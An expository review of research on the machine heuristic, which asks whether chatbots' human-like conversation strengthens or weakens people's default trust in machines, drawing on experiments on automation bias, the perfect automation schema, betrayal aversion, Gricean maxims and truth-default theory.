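# Does human-like conversation strengthen or weaken people's default trust in machines?

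## What the machine heuristic is and how to tell whether it has changed

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people assume that a source is accurate, objective and unbiased because it is a machine. Communication researchers use the idea to explain why people can trust a news feed or a booking system more than a person doing the same job. The idea dates from a time when computers mostly presented information in non-conversational forms, such as tables, search results and error messages. People now often get information from chatbots, which answer in dialogue, use the word "I", and include phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "sorry, I made a mistake". This manner suggests the human failings that people who rely on the heuristic assume machines don't have.

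It is not obvious how that affects the shortcut. An expression of doubt might remind a user that the system can be wrong, or it might seem candid and make the next answer more believable. Alternatively, the user's opinion of machines might stay the same while a friendly tone makes one particular answer harder to refuse. A survey question such as "how much do you trust this AI?" cannot separate these outcomes.

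### Sundar's model of credibility cues

S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Pennsylvania State University, introduced the machine heuristic in *The MAIN Model* (2008), which examines how young people judge online information when its source is unclear. A story might pass from a wire service to a newspaper's site, then to a newsgroup, and finally to the reader in a friend's email. Readers cannot assess every source in such a chain, so they rely on cues. A cue is anything in the presentation that can trigger a heuristic, a stored rule of judgement such as "experts' statements can be trusted". Readers then use the rule to estimate quality, often with little attention to the content. Sundar grouped cues by the feature of the technology that carries them: modality (text, sound or video), agency, interactivity and navigability. The machine heuristic falls under agency, which concerns who or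 what the user takes to be the source.

Sundar's evidence came from an earlier experiment with Clifford Nass. Participants read identical online news stories, which the experimenters said had been chosen by news editors, the computer, other users or the participants themselves. Participants rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer, rather than editors, had chosen them. Sundar suggested that this was probably because people assume a machine selects without ideological bias. Participants liked the stories even more when they thought other users had chosen them, which Sundar attributed to a different rule, that what others like is probably good.

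People use a heuristic only under three conditions, which Sundar took from earlier research on persuasion. They have to notice the cue, the heuristic has to come readily to mind, and it has to seem relevant to the judgement. People are often unaware that they have used a heuristic and report only that the message felt credible, so it is hard to study heuristics by asking people why they believed something.

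Sundar also predicted that a machine-like look should lead users to credit an interface with objectivity and other mechanical qualities, while a human-like look is "likely to detract from this heuristic". This prediction concerns only the machine heuristic, and Sundar did not conclude that a human look lowers credibility overall. Voice, language and personality also trigger what Sundar called the social presence heuristic, which rests on the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. Sundar proposed that it "may toggle" with the machine heuristic, and that the content determines which helps more. Machine-like objectivity is an advantage in selecting news, while social presence may do more for emotional or personal matters. Sundar's example was Ramona, an early online chatbot to which people with little or no experience of it readily disclosed personal things.

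In the same model, dialogue supplies further cues. Replies that build on a user's earlier messages can seem relevant and reliable. A smooth exchange can lead users to judge a system as they would a person they hit it off with. So even in the theory that gave rise to the machine heuristic, a chatbot could lose credibility in one way and gain it in another.

### The credit card experiment

Eleven years later, Sundar and Jinyoung Kim ran an experiment that linked the effect of a machine source to people's prior beliefs about machines. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), they asked 160 people to book a flight online. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and each used either a human or a machine chat agent to find and buy the ticket. After returning the flight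 information, the agent asked for their credit card details, and they reported how likely they were to provide them. Sundar and Kim used five statements about interacting with machines to measure how strongly each person already believed in the machine heuristic.

Participants were more willing to give their card details to a machine travel agent than to a human one, but this depended on their prior beliefs about machines. People who believed strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy were more willing than weak believers to disclose information to the machine, although the two groups did not differ in what they would disclose to the human. Among people who did not hold the belief, it made no difference whether the agent was a machine or a human.

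This pattern excludes some rival explanations. If strong believers were just more trusting in general, they would have been freer with the human agent too. If the machine's advantage came from convenience or novelty, it should have appeared among non-believers as well. The pattern fits the account Sundar and Kim favoured, in which a cue on the interface ("this is a machine") activates a belief that some people hold and others do not. Sundar concluded that designers could raise trust by labelling a system as machine-based, with no human in the loop, and that people with a high degree of trust in machines need only a subtle indication.

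Participants in the 2019 experiment only stated an intention to hand over card details, which is easier than handing them over. The researchers measured the belief rather than assigning it, so some other trait that goes along with it could explain part of the result. The belief has also been defined in slightly different ways. Sundar wrote in 2008 about objectivity in choosing news, while the 2019 experiment concerned security and discretion. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* gives a more recent working definition, which concerns the objectivity and accuracy of machine-generated content. Somebody can think that a machine will not leak a card number and still doubt what it writes about vaccines.

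### A scale for the belief, and its negative form

Results are hard to compare when researchers each write their own handful of questions. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, built a standard questionnaire through three studies with 1,129 participants in total. They drew candidate items from a formal analysis of the concept and an open-ended survey of 270 people. They then gave the items to 448 people and used exploratory factor analysis, which finds answers that rise and fall together, to see how many separate dimensions the items covered. A third survey, of 411 people, checked whether the same structure held in a new sample.

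The result is a seven-item scale that measures each person's level of belief, together with six sets of descriptions of machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Yang and Sundar treat the six sets as formative indicators, which means that they jointly make up the belief, as income and schooling make up social status, and need not correlate with one another.

Two of the six descriptions, "rigid" and "superfluous", are negative, and only "fair" is close to objectivity. Many experiments use perceived objectivity, a rating of how unbiased a source seems, as a stand-in for the machine heuristic. On this evidence, it measures only part of the heuristic, and it could miss a good deal when a chatbot talks like a person. For example, a hedge might make a system seem both less expert and less rigid, and a researcher who asked only about bias would miss both changes.

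Beliefs about machines can also make people trust them less. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgements. The negative heuristic can be summarised as "it is a machine, so it is rigid and misses context". The same trait can support both beliefs, since people can see consistency as reliability or as rigidity. In a radio interview published by WUSF (2015), the researcher Berkeley Dietvorst pointed out that an algorithm with the same information produces the same forecast every time, whereas people's forecasts vary.

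Because people can apply either rule, an average showing equal trust in AI and humans can hide two opposite reactions. In *When AI moderates online content* (2022), Molina and Sundar ran an experiment with 676 people on moderating posts for hate speech or suicidal thoughts. They varied whether the moderator was an AI, a human or both, how much the system revealed about its workings, and whether it flagged the post. On average, people trusted the AI as much as the human. According to Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences, trust depended on whether the AI made people think of accuracy and objectivity or of an inability to judge the nuances of language. In *When an AI Says It Is False* (2026), Liao, Lee and colleagues asked 291 US adults to judge human and automated fact-checkers, and found that both the positive and the negative heuristic predicted how much people trusted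 the fact-checker.

If a human-like manner makes a machine seem less mechanical, users may see it as less objective, but they may also be less likely to suspect that it misses context. Trust could rise or fall depending on the task and on which belief the user already held.

### Neighbouring ideas

Three other terms describe what people do with machine advice, and the machine heuristic is one possible reason they do it. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion and ignore contradictory information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct. Algorithm appreciation, a term from Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), is a preference for algorithmic over human judgement. The University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans* adds that people rely more on algorithms as tasks get harder. Algorithm aversion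 is the reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Some researchers trace this reluctance to a perfect automation schema, the expectation that a machine makes almost no errors.

Appreciation and aversion need not conflict, because a person can prefer an algorithm until they see it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues note that the best-known paper on aversion is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, but that others have cited it as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general.

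A different tradition starts from the observation that people treat computers socially. In *Computers are Social Actors* (1994), Nass and colleagues argued that people apply the rules of human interaction to computers without thinking, even though they know that computers have no feelings or intentions. In a 1997 experiment, when a computer had "helped" people, they did more work for it in return. In another experiment, viewers rated identical news segments as higher in quality on a television labeled "News Television" than on one labeled "News and Entertainment Television". Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that a few features are enough to trigger this social behavior: output in words, responses to what the user does, and a job that people traditionally do. Chatbots have all of these to a greater degree than the computers of the 1990s did.

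When researchers repeated the theory's early experiments about 30 years later, people no longer showed the same social responses to desktop computers. Greater exposure to computers may have changed how people respond to them, and people may be developing separate scripts for interacting with machines. The case for social responses to chatbots is probably better than for desktop computers because chatbots give much stronger social cues, but it needs its own evidence.

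Under the theory, people can find a machine credible without relying on beliefs about machines. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) says that human-like cues encourage people to draw on familiar social expectations about competence, responsibility, trustworthiness and care. A user with no view on whether machines are objective might still accept a chatbot's answer out of something like politeness, or because it sounded like a competent person's. But people who respond socially to a machine do not necessarily believe it. E.-J. Lee found in 2010 that participants liked a computer that flattered them better than one that made generic comments, yet were more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answer. This suspicion required spare attention and disappeared when participants had a second task to do at the same time.

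### Trust, reliance and discernment

Trust is an attitude, while reliance means acting on a system's answer, which experimenters usually measure as agreement with the answer. The two often go together, but a person can have one without the other. Someone may trust a navigation app and still look at the road signs because looking is easy. Someone else may rely on a chatbot's summary of a contract without trusting it much, because the alternative is to read the contract.

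What people believe about machines in general can also differ from how they judge a particular answer. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, showed 480 people fact-checks by a human, an AI or the two together. The AI fact-checks evoked a stronger machine heuristic, but people rated their quality lower. A researcher who measured only one of these would have concluded that the machine label helped or that it hurt, depending on which one they measured.

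People can hold either kind of belief and still reject right answers, which is underreliance, or accept wrong ones, which is overreliance. *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, an article on AI in medicine, describes reliance as a spectrum from utter rejection to blind acceptance, with risks for patients at both ends. *Learning From the Slips of Others* treats trust as well placed when it matches how trustworthy the automation is. By that standard, a rise in trust is an improvement only for people who had too little.

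Discernment is the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. It can fall while trust rises, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose readers of a plain page accept 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. A designer rewrites the same answers as friendly conversation, and acceptance rises to 85% for right answers and 65% for wrong ones. Users now agree with the system more often and would very likely report more trust in it, but their discernment has fallen from 30 percentage points to 20.

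Whether conversation helps or harms these invented users depends on how often the system is right. A decision is correct when a user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. If p is the share of the system's answers that are right, conversation adds 5p percentage points of correct acceptances and removes 15(1 − p) points of correct rejections. The net change is 20p − 15, so users make more correct decisions only when p is above 0.75. If the system is right half the time, correct decisions fall from 65% to 60%. If it is right 90% of the time, they rise from 77% to 80%, even though users have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and the wrong answers they accept have risen from 5% to 6.5% of all answers. Greater acceptance of a good system can therefore improve decisions on average while making people more likely to accept its wrong answers.

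### Crossing source with style

Conversation might make any source more convincing. A doctor who talks a patient through a diagnosis, for example, may well persuade better than a leaflet, and beliefs about machines would not explain the difference. So if an experiment finds that people believe a chatbot more than a plain page with the same content, that alone does not show that conversation has strengthened the machine heuristic.

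A study can solve this problem by varying source and style independently. Some participants believe that the information comes from a machine, and others that it comes from a human. Within each group, some see the information as plain text and others as conversation, with the same content in both. The effect of conversation for the machine minus its effect for the human is called an interaction. The table gives three invented scenarios, with belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

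| Invented scenario | Machine, plain | Machine, conversational | Human, plain | Human, conversational | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation persuades, whatever the source | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| The machine's advantage shrinks | 60 | 64 | 50 | 60 | −6 |
| The machine's advantage grows | 60 | 75 | 50 | 60 | +5 |

In all three scenarios, people believe the conversational machine more than the plain one, so an experiment without human sources would show each time that chat makes machines more credible. Yet in one scenario the machine's lead over the human drops from 10 points to 4, as expected if a human-like manner weakens the special standing of machines. If conversation changes belief in machines as such, its effect must differ between machine and human sources, because an equal rise for both is evidence only that conversation persuades.

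The test can produce both false positives and false negatives. An interaction may arise for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, such as people finding a chatty machine odd. It may also be an artefact of the scale, because a source that starts at 95 has little room to rise and an equally strong effect on it would look smaller. An interaction of zero might result from two effects that cancel, since conversation could weaken the assumption of objectivity while giving the machine a social presence that a human source already had. A good experiment would therefore also measure belief in machines directly, with a scale like Yang and Sundar's, and check whether any difference is concentrated among strong believers, as it was with the credit cards. It would also include right and wrong answers in every condition so that it could measure discernment.

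Going by the three conditions in Sundar's model, a human-like manner could make users overlook that the source is a machine, make the rule seem irrelevant to the conversation, or alter the rule itself. Only an altered rule is a lasting change in what people think of machines, and it would show in how they treat the next machine they meet, including one that does not talk. A ten-minute experiment that ends with questions about the chatbot participants just used is poorly suited to detecting such a change.

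Much of the existing evidence covers only part of this grid. In the flight-booking experiment, Sundar and Kim compared a machine chat agent with a human one. They found that a machine can keep an advantage in a chat window, at least for card details and among people who believe in the machine heuristic. They did not test a plain booking form, so it is unclear whether its advantage would have been larger.

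Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short tweet, accurate or inaccurate, in the profile of a human journalist or an AI news bot. The type of source had no significant effect in the full sample. A difference appeared only among people high in the machine heuristic, and only in an analysis the researchers added afterwards, so it supports the 2019 pattern weakly. Across the full sample, which included people who saw a human journalist, participants who endorsed the heuristic also gave higher ratings for credibility, objectivity and accuracy. Such questionnaires may therefore partly measure a general readiness to believe what one reads.

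In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched 30 adults work through science-related dilemmas with Microsoft's Bing-Chat and with Google Search, and then interviewed them. Twelve relied on the machine heuristic with the chatbot, and none did with the search engine. Conversation may not explain this difference, which appears to be the reverse of what Sundar predicted, because the two machines differed in much more than manner. Bing-Chat wrote a single answer with its sources attached, while Google returned pages that participants had to open and judge for themselves. The sessions also took place in the summer of 2023, when 77% of internet users in the participants' country had heard of generative AI but never used it. The interviews do show that people can still rely on the heuristic when a machine converses with them. All 30 participants conversed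 with the chatbot, and none of them used the conversation to test whether its answers were credible.

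## The case that human-like conversation weakens deference to machines

Sundar predicted in 2008 that a human-like look would detract from the machine heuristic. The fuller version of that prediction is an argument about displacement, in which conversation brings in the standards people use for each other and pushes out the ones they use for machines. It has four steps:

1. People defer to machines because they see them as following fixed rules, with no feelings or interests that could bias the result.
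2. Dialogue, displays of emotion and the word "I" lead people to judge a machine as they would judge a person, as the theory of computers as social actors holds.
3. People know that a person can be mistaken, and can have motives for giving one answer and not another.
4. The presumption of accuracy and objectivity therefore lapses, and the chatbot becomes one more fallible speaker.

A station timetable that lists a train at 9:14 gives a traveller little reason to wonder about its author. If a chatbot answers "I think it's 9:14, but I'd double-check," the traveller has reason to wonder whether it knows or is guessing, as they would with a stranger on the platform.

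Human-like conversation can weaken deference even when users remember that the chatbot is software. Someone discussing a family quarrel with it may still believe that machines are unbiased but not find that belief relevant.

Losing the presumption lowers trust only where people trust the machine more than a person in the same role, and often they don't. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments on loan decisions, X-ray evaluation and industrial process control. Participants received support from an artificial intelligence, a conventional decision support system or a human. They generally trusted the human more than either technical system, whatever the task. In settings like these, people could trust a machine more if they judged it by human standards, although they would not automatically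 trust it as much as a qualified colleague.

People who judge a machine as they would a person also may not conclude that it is fallible. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) agree that people rarely see industrial automation as a social agent and that they judge chatbots by social cues. Yet they conclude that trust in chatbots is often higher and quicker to form, because people take fluency and politeness as signs of competence. The displacement argument holds only if the human standards people apply to chatbots give them more reason to doubt than to believe.

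### The perfect automation schema

The best-known evidence for this position comes from research on automated aids that did not converse. Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University in Oklahoma, and colleagues studied students who looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the task, in which about 200 slides each appeared for roughly three quarters of a second and about half contained a soldier. A "contrast detector" displayed its own result, either the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

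When students saw the detector's verdict before making their own decisions, they tended to rely on it too much. They erred on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong, against 13% of those where it was right, and this pattern held whether the detector was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. In other experiments, students made their decisions before seeing the detector's verdict. They then chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would determine their reward, a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer on ten random trials. Of the students who had learned that the detector performed far better than they did, 81% still chose their own decisions.

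This difference matters for chatbots because they usually answer before the user has formed a view, as in the condition that produced overreliance.

The idea of a perfect automation schema came from comparing machine aids with human ones. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, reported three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students favoured automated aids over human aids in questionnaires but were more likely to underuse the automated ones in the task. To explain this mismatch, the researchers assumed that people expect automation to be perfect. Someone who expects almost no errors from a machine will take each one as a sign that something is wrong with it, but will not be very surprised when a human aid makes a mistake.

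In three further studies with the same kind of task, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003, *The role of trust in automation reliance*) found that students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had been told why the aid might err.

Poornima Madhavan's dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization of Decision Support Systems* (2005), then varied how much people expected of the adviser. Participants screened airline luggage with advice from a human or an automated aid, described as either a novice or an expert. They depended more on the "novice" machine than on the "novice" human. When "expert" machines made errors, however, participants' reliance on them dropped significantly relative to "expert" humans. This fits the schema well, since the label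 "expert" should raise expectations of a machine to their highest. But participants' stated trust remained higher in automation than in humans throughout, even though errors reduced their reliance on the "expert" machines. Madhavan and the dissertation's supervisor, Douglas Wiegmann, later compared trust in humans with trust in automation in a review, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007).

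The later paper *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that splits the schema into high expectations of automation and an all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. The two correlated only weakly, and only the all-or-none belief significantly predicted a loss of trust after errors. A chatbot that admits doubt might therefore lower a user's expectations without changing the belief that predicts this loss of trust. A user with a strong all-or-none belief might even take the admission as evidence that the system is broken.

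The schema's starting point, a general preference for machines, is also less certain than it was. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that recent research contradicts the earlier evidence. One example is the 2022 predecessor to their paper. In another, *Who's the real expert here?*, participants chose a route for a military convoy with advice from human and automated advisers of differing expertise, and they tended to trust the human.

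### What an admission of doubt should do

The contrast detector displayed "present" or "absent" in the same way whether it was right or wrong. Users could learn that it was fallible only by catching an error or being told by someone else. A chatbot that writes "I'm not sure, but" shows users that it can be wrong before it makes an error. If people begin by expecting perfection, the hedge contradicts that expectation, which should lead them to check more and defer less.

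It is less certain whether people bring that expectation to chatbots. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* applies the schema to early users of ChatGPT, many of whom trusted its output even though it sometimes contained invented references. The same passage offers a rival explanation, that people trusted the system because they stood to gain from using it.

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, separated a human-like manner from the information it can carry. They model trust as a person's confidence that they can predict a machine's errors, so unexpected errors damage it more than expected ones. In their experiment, 98 undergraduates identified the class and heading of ships in 96 periscope images, with advice from a system called SAM that was right half the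 time. SAM appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens. Its voice stayed flat, rose and fell at random, or rose, as in a question, on whichever part of the advice was wrong.

Participants rated the humanoid and both varied voices as more human-like. But the humanoid appearance had no detectable effect on their trust, how accurately they used the advice or their confidence in accepting it. The voice that signalled real uncertainty improved all three compared with both the monotone and the random voice.

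This only partly supports the position. Participants used a spoken sign of doubt to decide when to defer, which fits the position. But the human-like features that carried no information did not reduce trust, and participants trusted the voice that expressed doubt more than the monotone. The system's doubts were perfectly accurate, which made them far more useful than a hedge that a chatbot attaches to right and wrong answers alike.

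### Agency and betrayal

People might also trust a human-like machine less because its failures would hurt more. Vanneste and Puranam's *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency* develops this idea into a theory that starts from perceived agency, the impression that a system can think, plan and act. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, a plain-language account of their work, lists a name, a gender and a voice as examples of features that suggest agency.

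In their theory, perceived agency affects trust in three ways. It makes the system seem more capable, which raises trust. It also makes trust depend more on the system's trustworthiness and less on its designer's: "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." Finally, it makes the prospect of being let down worse, because people are averse to betrayal and feel it more keenly from something that seems to have had a choice. The net effect can be more trust or less, and they say only that human-like design may backfire.

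A simple decision rule, which is not taken from their article, shows how this differs from displacement, which lowers the user's estimate p of the probability that an answer is right. If a user gains one unit by accepting a right answer and loses one by accepting a wrong one, accepting is worthwhile when p exceeds 50%. If a wrong answer from a human-like machine also makes the user feel betrayed, an added loss of k, the user should accept only if p > (1 − p)(1 + k). This means that p must exceed (1 + k)/(2 + k), which is 67% when k equals 1. A user who gives the system a 60% chance of being right would then accept the answer from a plain machine and refuse it from a human-like one, without thinking the human-like one any less accurate. If the human-like manner also made the machine seem more capable and raised the estimate to 70%, the user would accept its answer.

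Some evidence supports the premise that people dread betrayal by a human more than an equally likely loss to a machine. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo used a trust game, in which one player puts money at risk and depends on another player not to exploit it. The other player was either a human or a machine that reproduced human choices with the same probabilities. Participants trusted the human less, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to uncertainty and beliefs about how others would behave. This finding extends to chatbots only if a human-like manner makes people respond to a machine more as they would to a human. Trusting another player with money also differs from believing an answer, where the usual danger is a mistake rather than exploitation.

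### Predictions and how they could fail

If this position is right, people should judge a machine as less objective in a chat than on a static page with the same content. A large enough experiment that found equal or higher perceived objectivity in chat would refute this. The displacement argument also implies that the drop should be larger for a machine than for a human source, because people never presumed the human was objective.

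If this argument is right, people should also accept an answer less often when it is hedged than when it is not. But that result would be weak evidence that conversation had made the machine seem more human, because expressed confidence also affects reliance on machines that don't converse. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994), people were more likely to accept an automated diagnosis when the system displayed higher confidence in it, and so more likely to accept a wrong one. They also examined less of the available information. A better experiment would compare "I'm not sure, but" with a plain "low confidence" label. It would also measure reliance on later answers without a hedge, which should stay lower if people no longer expect the machine to be perfect.

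The remaining prediction is that people will react more mildly to a human-like machine's errors because they expected less of it. de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, call this trust resilience. The prediction fails if the same visible error reduces trust and reliance at least as much for a human-like machine as for a plain one. Researchers need to measure both trust and reliance. In two simulated process-control experiments, Lewandowsky and colleagues' *The dynamics of trust* (2000) found that trust in human partners was less closely tied to task allocation than trust in automation was. If people treat chatbots somewhat like human partners, their trust ratings may be a poorer guide to what they do.

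The betrayal argument implies the opposite, that an error should feel worse when it comes from something that seems to have agency. Someone who holds both arguments could explain either result after the fact. They could make the combination testable by predicting milder reactions to honest mistakes and harsher ones to answers that serve someone else's interests, such as a recommendation that turns out to be an advertisement. But Vanneste and Puranam, writing in INSEAD Knowledge, apply the betrayal argument both to systems that fail and to systems that act against the user's interests.

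Milder reactions also complicate the claim that conversation weakens deference, because a user who expects less may forgive more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people accept 90% of a plain machine's answers until they see an error and 60% afterwards, but 80% and then 75% of a chatbot's. Over 20 answers, they accept fewer from the chatbot only if the first visible error comes after more than 12 answers. If it comes earlier, as it tends to with an unreliable system, they accept more from the chatbot.

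In their 2003 soldier-detection studies, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people trusted and relied on an automated aid more when they knew why it might err, even when the trust was unwarranted. A chatbot's warning that it sometimes invents references gives users a similar explanation, so it might also increase their trust.

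## The case that it strengthens deference, and the case that it changes the reason for it

Conversation might also make people accept more of what a machine tells them. One explanation is that conversation adds to the machine's authority. Users still think of a chatbot as a machine with vast data and no personal stake in the answer, and its articulate, immediate replies also make it look competent. Another explanation is that users stop treating it as an instrument and believe it for the same reasons they believe people who talk to them. Under either explanation, people would accept more from a chatbot than from a plain page, so greater acceptance alone doesn't show which is right.

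The two can also operate together. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how users overlook risks in AI agents, includes both among the reasons people trust them. An agent's fluent, confident behaviour makes it seem a credible source, and its conversational style leads users to apply social rules of trust without realising it.

### Adding to the machine's authority

Gulati and Oliver name four things that drive trust in chatbots: fluent and coherent language, social presence, prompt and consistent replies, and ease of use. All but social presence could make a machine seem more authoritative without making it seem like a person. They attribute the influence of fluency partly to the halo effect, in which people who notice one good trait assume others. Prompt and consistent replies lead users to expect reliability, even if no one has checked the answers. Gulati and Oliver argue from earlier research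 and report no new data.

*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a small study of software help, found this kind of deference. Of its 16 participants, 14 assumed that an assistant was correct because its response was well formatted. One kept trusting ChatGPT after it recommended a "Zigzag" menu option that did not exist in the program. Another said of the assistant that "he is better than me", which fits either explanation, since the participant credited the system with superior ability and also called it "he". The study does not show that conversation was responsible, because a printed manual with the same numbered steps might have been just as convincing.

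In Penn State's *Q&A*, Sundar says ChatGPT seems authoritative because its replies are well organised and respond to everything the user has typed so far. Users feel that they have received an answer to their own question, although it is often generic. Yet interviews by Sundar's group suggest that conversation can raise trust in a system without making people believe its answers. The few people interviewed, mostly from higher education, liked being able to converse with ChatGPT and trusted the system more as a result, but they remained sceptical of its results because it did not give references as Google and Wikipedia do.

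In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter (2024) in which participants estimated quantities with the help of advice that ChatGPT had generated beforehand. Some saw only a number, some also saw a verbal explanation, and others could ask for one. Participants gave the advice more weight when they saw an explanation or could ask for one. They gave it less weight when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor, so they were not simply responding to the presence of words. But an explanation also supplies reasons, and the experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so the result cannot show whether participants became more willing to defer to a machine as such.

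Conversation could also give machines more authority by weakening the negative machine heuristic. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, an account of the 2026 experiment by Liao and colleagues, reports that participants trusted AI more to scan posts for warning signs and humans more to piece together evidence. A chatbot that weighs sources and answers follow-up questions displays the skill people thought machines lacked. Users might then trust it more without thinking it any more objective.

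Some users may not want a chatbot to have a human manner. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026) reports preliminary observations suggesting that some people expect extreme efficiency and precision from high-performing models, and may see humility or tact as wasted words. A chatbot would gain authority with these users by being articulate but lose some by being chatty.

The belief that a chatbot has no stake in its answers can also be wrong. Gulati and Oliver compare chatbots, whose goals come from the company that deploys them, to highly skilled salespeople, and point to plans to put advertising in ChatGPT's output. The added-authority argument depends only on users believing that the machine is disinterested, so it implies that trust will fall if they stop believing this.

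### Two senses of fluency

"Fluency" can mean that language is well written, or that a statement is easy to process. Well-written language affects belief by leading people to infer that the writer knows the subject. Ease of processing is a feeling about the statement itself. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to judge a statement true if they have encountered it before or if the print is easy to read, neither of which is evidence about its author.

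Text that is easy to read often also looks skilfully written, but not always. A carefully drafted insurance contract can look like an expert's work and still be hard to read. A timetable entry such as "9:14" is easy to read but shows no skill. Researchers can change only the ease of reading by printing the same words in fainter type. Rewriting an answer in clumsy prose probably changes both.

It is reasonable to infer competence from good writing when the writer is a person, since people who know a subject generally explain it better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person speaks fluently 90% of the time when they are right and 45% of the time when they are wrong. A listener who thought an answer 60% likely to be right should raise that to 75% if the person says it fluently, because fluency is twice as common with right answers and so the odds double from 1.5 to 3. If a chatbot is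 equally fluent whether it is right or wrong, its fluency is not evidence that it is right, and the listener should stay at 60%. A listener who treats the chatbot's fluency like a person's will be 15 percentage points too confident.

The only support for the claim that conversation adds to a machine's authority is that well-written language is easy to process. Ease of processing should help any source, human or machine, that answers in short, plain turns. It can also mislead researchers who use perceived objectivity as a proxy for the machine heuristic. Consumers classify claims they have seen before as more objective than new ones, so a claim can come to seem more objective even when people's opinion of its source hasn't changed.

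### Trusting a speaker instead of an instrument

The replacement argument is that users come to believe chatbots the way they believe other people. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on its accuracy, while someone who hears from a neighbour that it is freezing outside also depends on the neighbour's honesty. As an article in The Conversation on chatbots and testimony points out, trust in a speaker is an extra reason to believe what they say.

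According to the philosopher Paul Grice, listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which means giving enough information but not too much (quantity), being truthful (quality), being relevant (relation) and being clear (manner). Grice's maxim of quality has two parts, which Gunlogson quotes in *De-Maxim-izing Quality*: "Do not say what you believe to be false" and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence."

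Grice's maxims can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that a speaker may have to choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying something without enough evidence. A cooperative speaker who lacks evidence can say less, so listeners have some reason to take detail as a sign of knowledge. A colleague who half remembers an article might say that it was in a medical journal a few years ago. A chatbot may instead give an author, a title and a page number for an article that does not exist, and a listener who takes detail as a sign of knowledge will find this more believable than the colleague's answer.

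Confidence can mislead in the same way. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) derives a norm from Grice that speakers should match the force of an assertion to their evidence. It contrasts the claim that some studies suggest sleep deprivation may impair one kind of memory with the claim that sleep deprivation "without question" damages every domain of thought. A listener who assumes the speaker follows the norm will infer that the speaker has much stronger evidence for the second claim.

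According to the University of Western Australia's *The unspoken rule of conversation*, chatbots usually give enough information and stay relevant and clear, but often break the maxim of quality by giving false answers that sound authoritative. Users have little reason to suspect this when a chatbot visibly follows the other three maxims.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, drew partly on Grice for truth-default theory. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine explains that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and until then it does not occur to them that they might be wrong to do so. Levine considers this useful because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time. People lean towards belief even when they consider that others might be lying. In an experiment that Levine and Steve McCornack published in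 1990, participants whom they had made highly suspicious still leaned towards believing. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, people asked to judge messages called 59% to 64% of them true, although they were right only 50% to 53% of the time.

*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to AI and opens with the example of students who used references that a chatbot had invented. The theory's explanation for such cases is that nothing about the references prompted the students to ask whether they were real.

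The theory concerns honesty, but a chatbot's usual failing is error, so applying the theory to chatbots requires an extra step. A friend can be honest and still misremember a date. To accept an answer, someone must presume both that the speaker is honest and that the speaker has adequate evidence, as in the second part of Grice's maxim. People might be less ready to presume the latter of a machine they know makes things up. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which users knew that language models invent answers and still scrutinised the answers only when the stakes were high. It warns that a chatbot's cooperative, non-confrontational tone may seem trustworthy and make users less vigilant.

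None of this requires users to believe that a chatbot is a person. *Anthropomorphism of computers* reports an experiment that varied how interactive a health website was and whether it showed a human-like character. The experiment tested separately whether users consciously believed the site was human-like and whether they evaluated it in human terms without thinking, and found evidence of the second.

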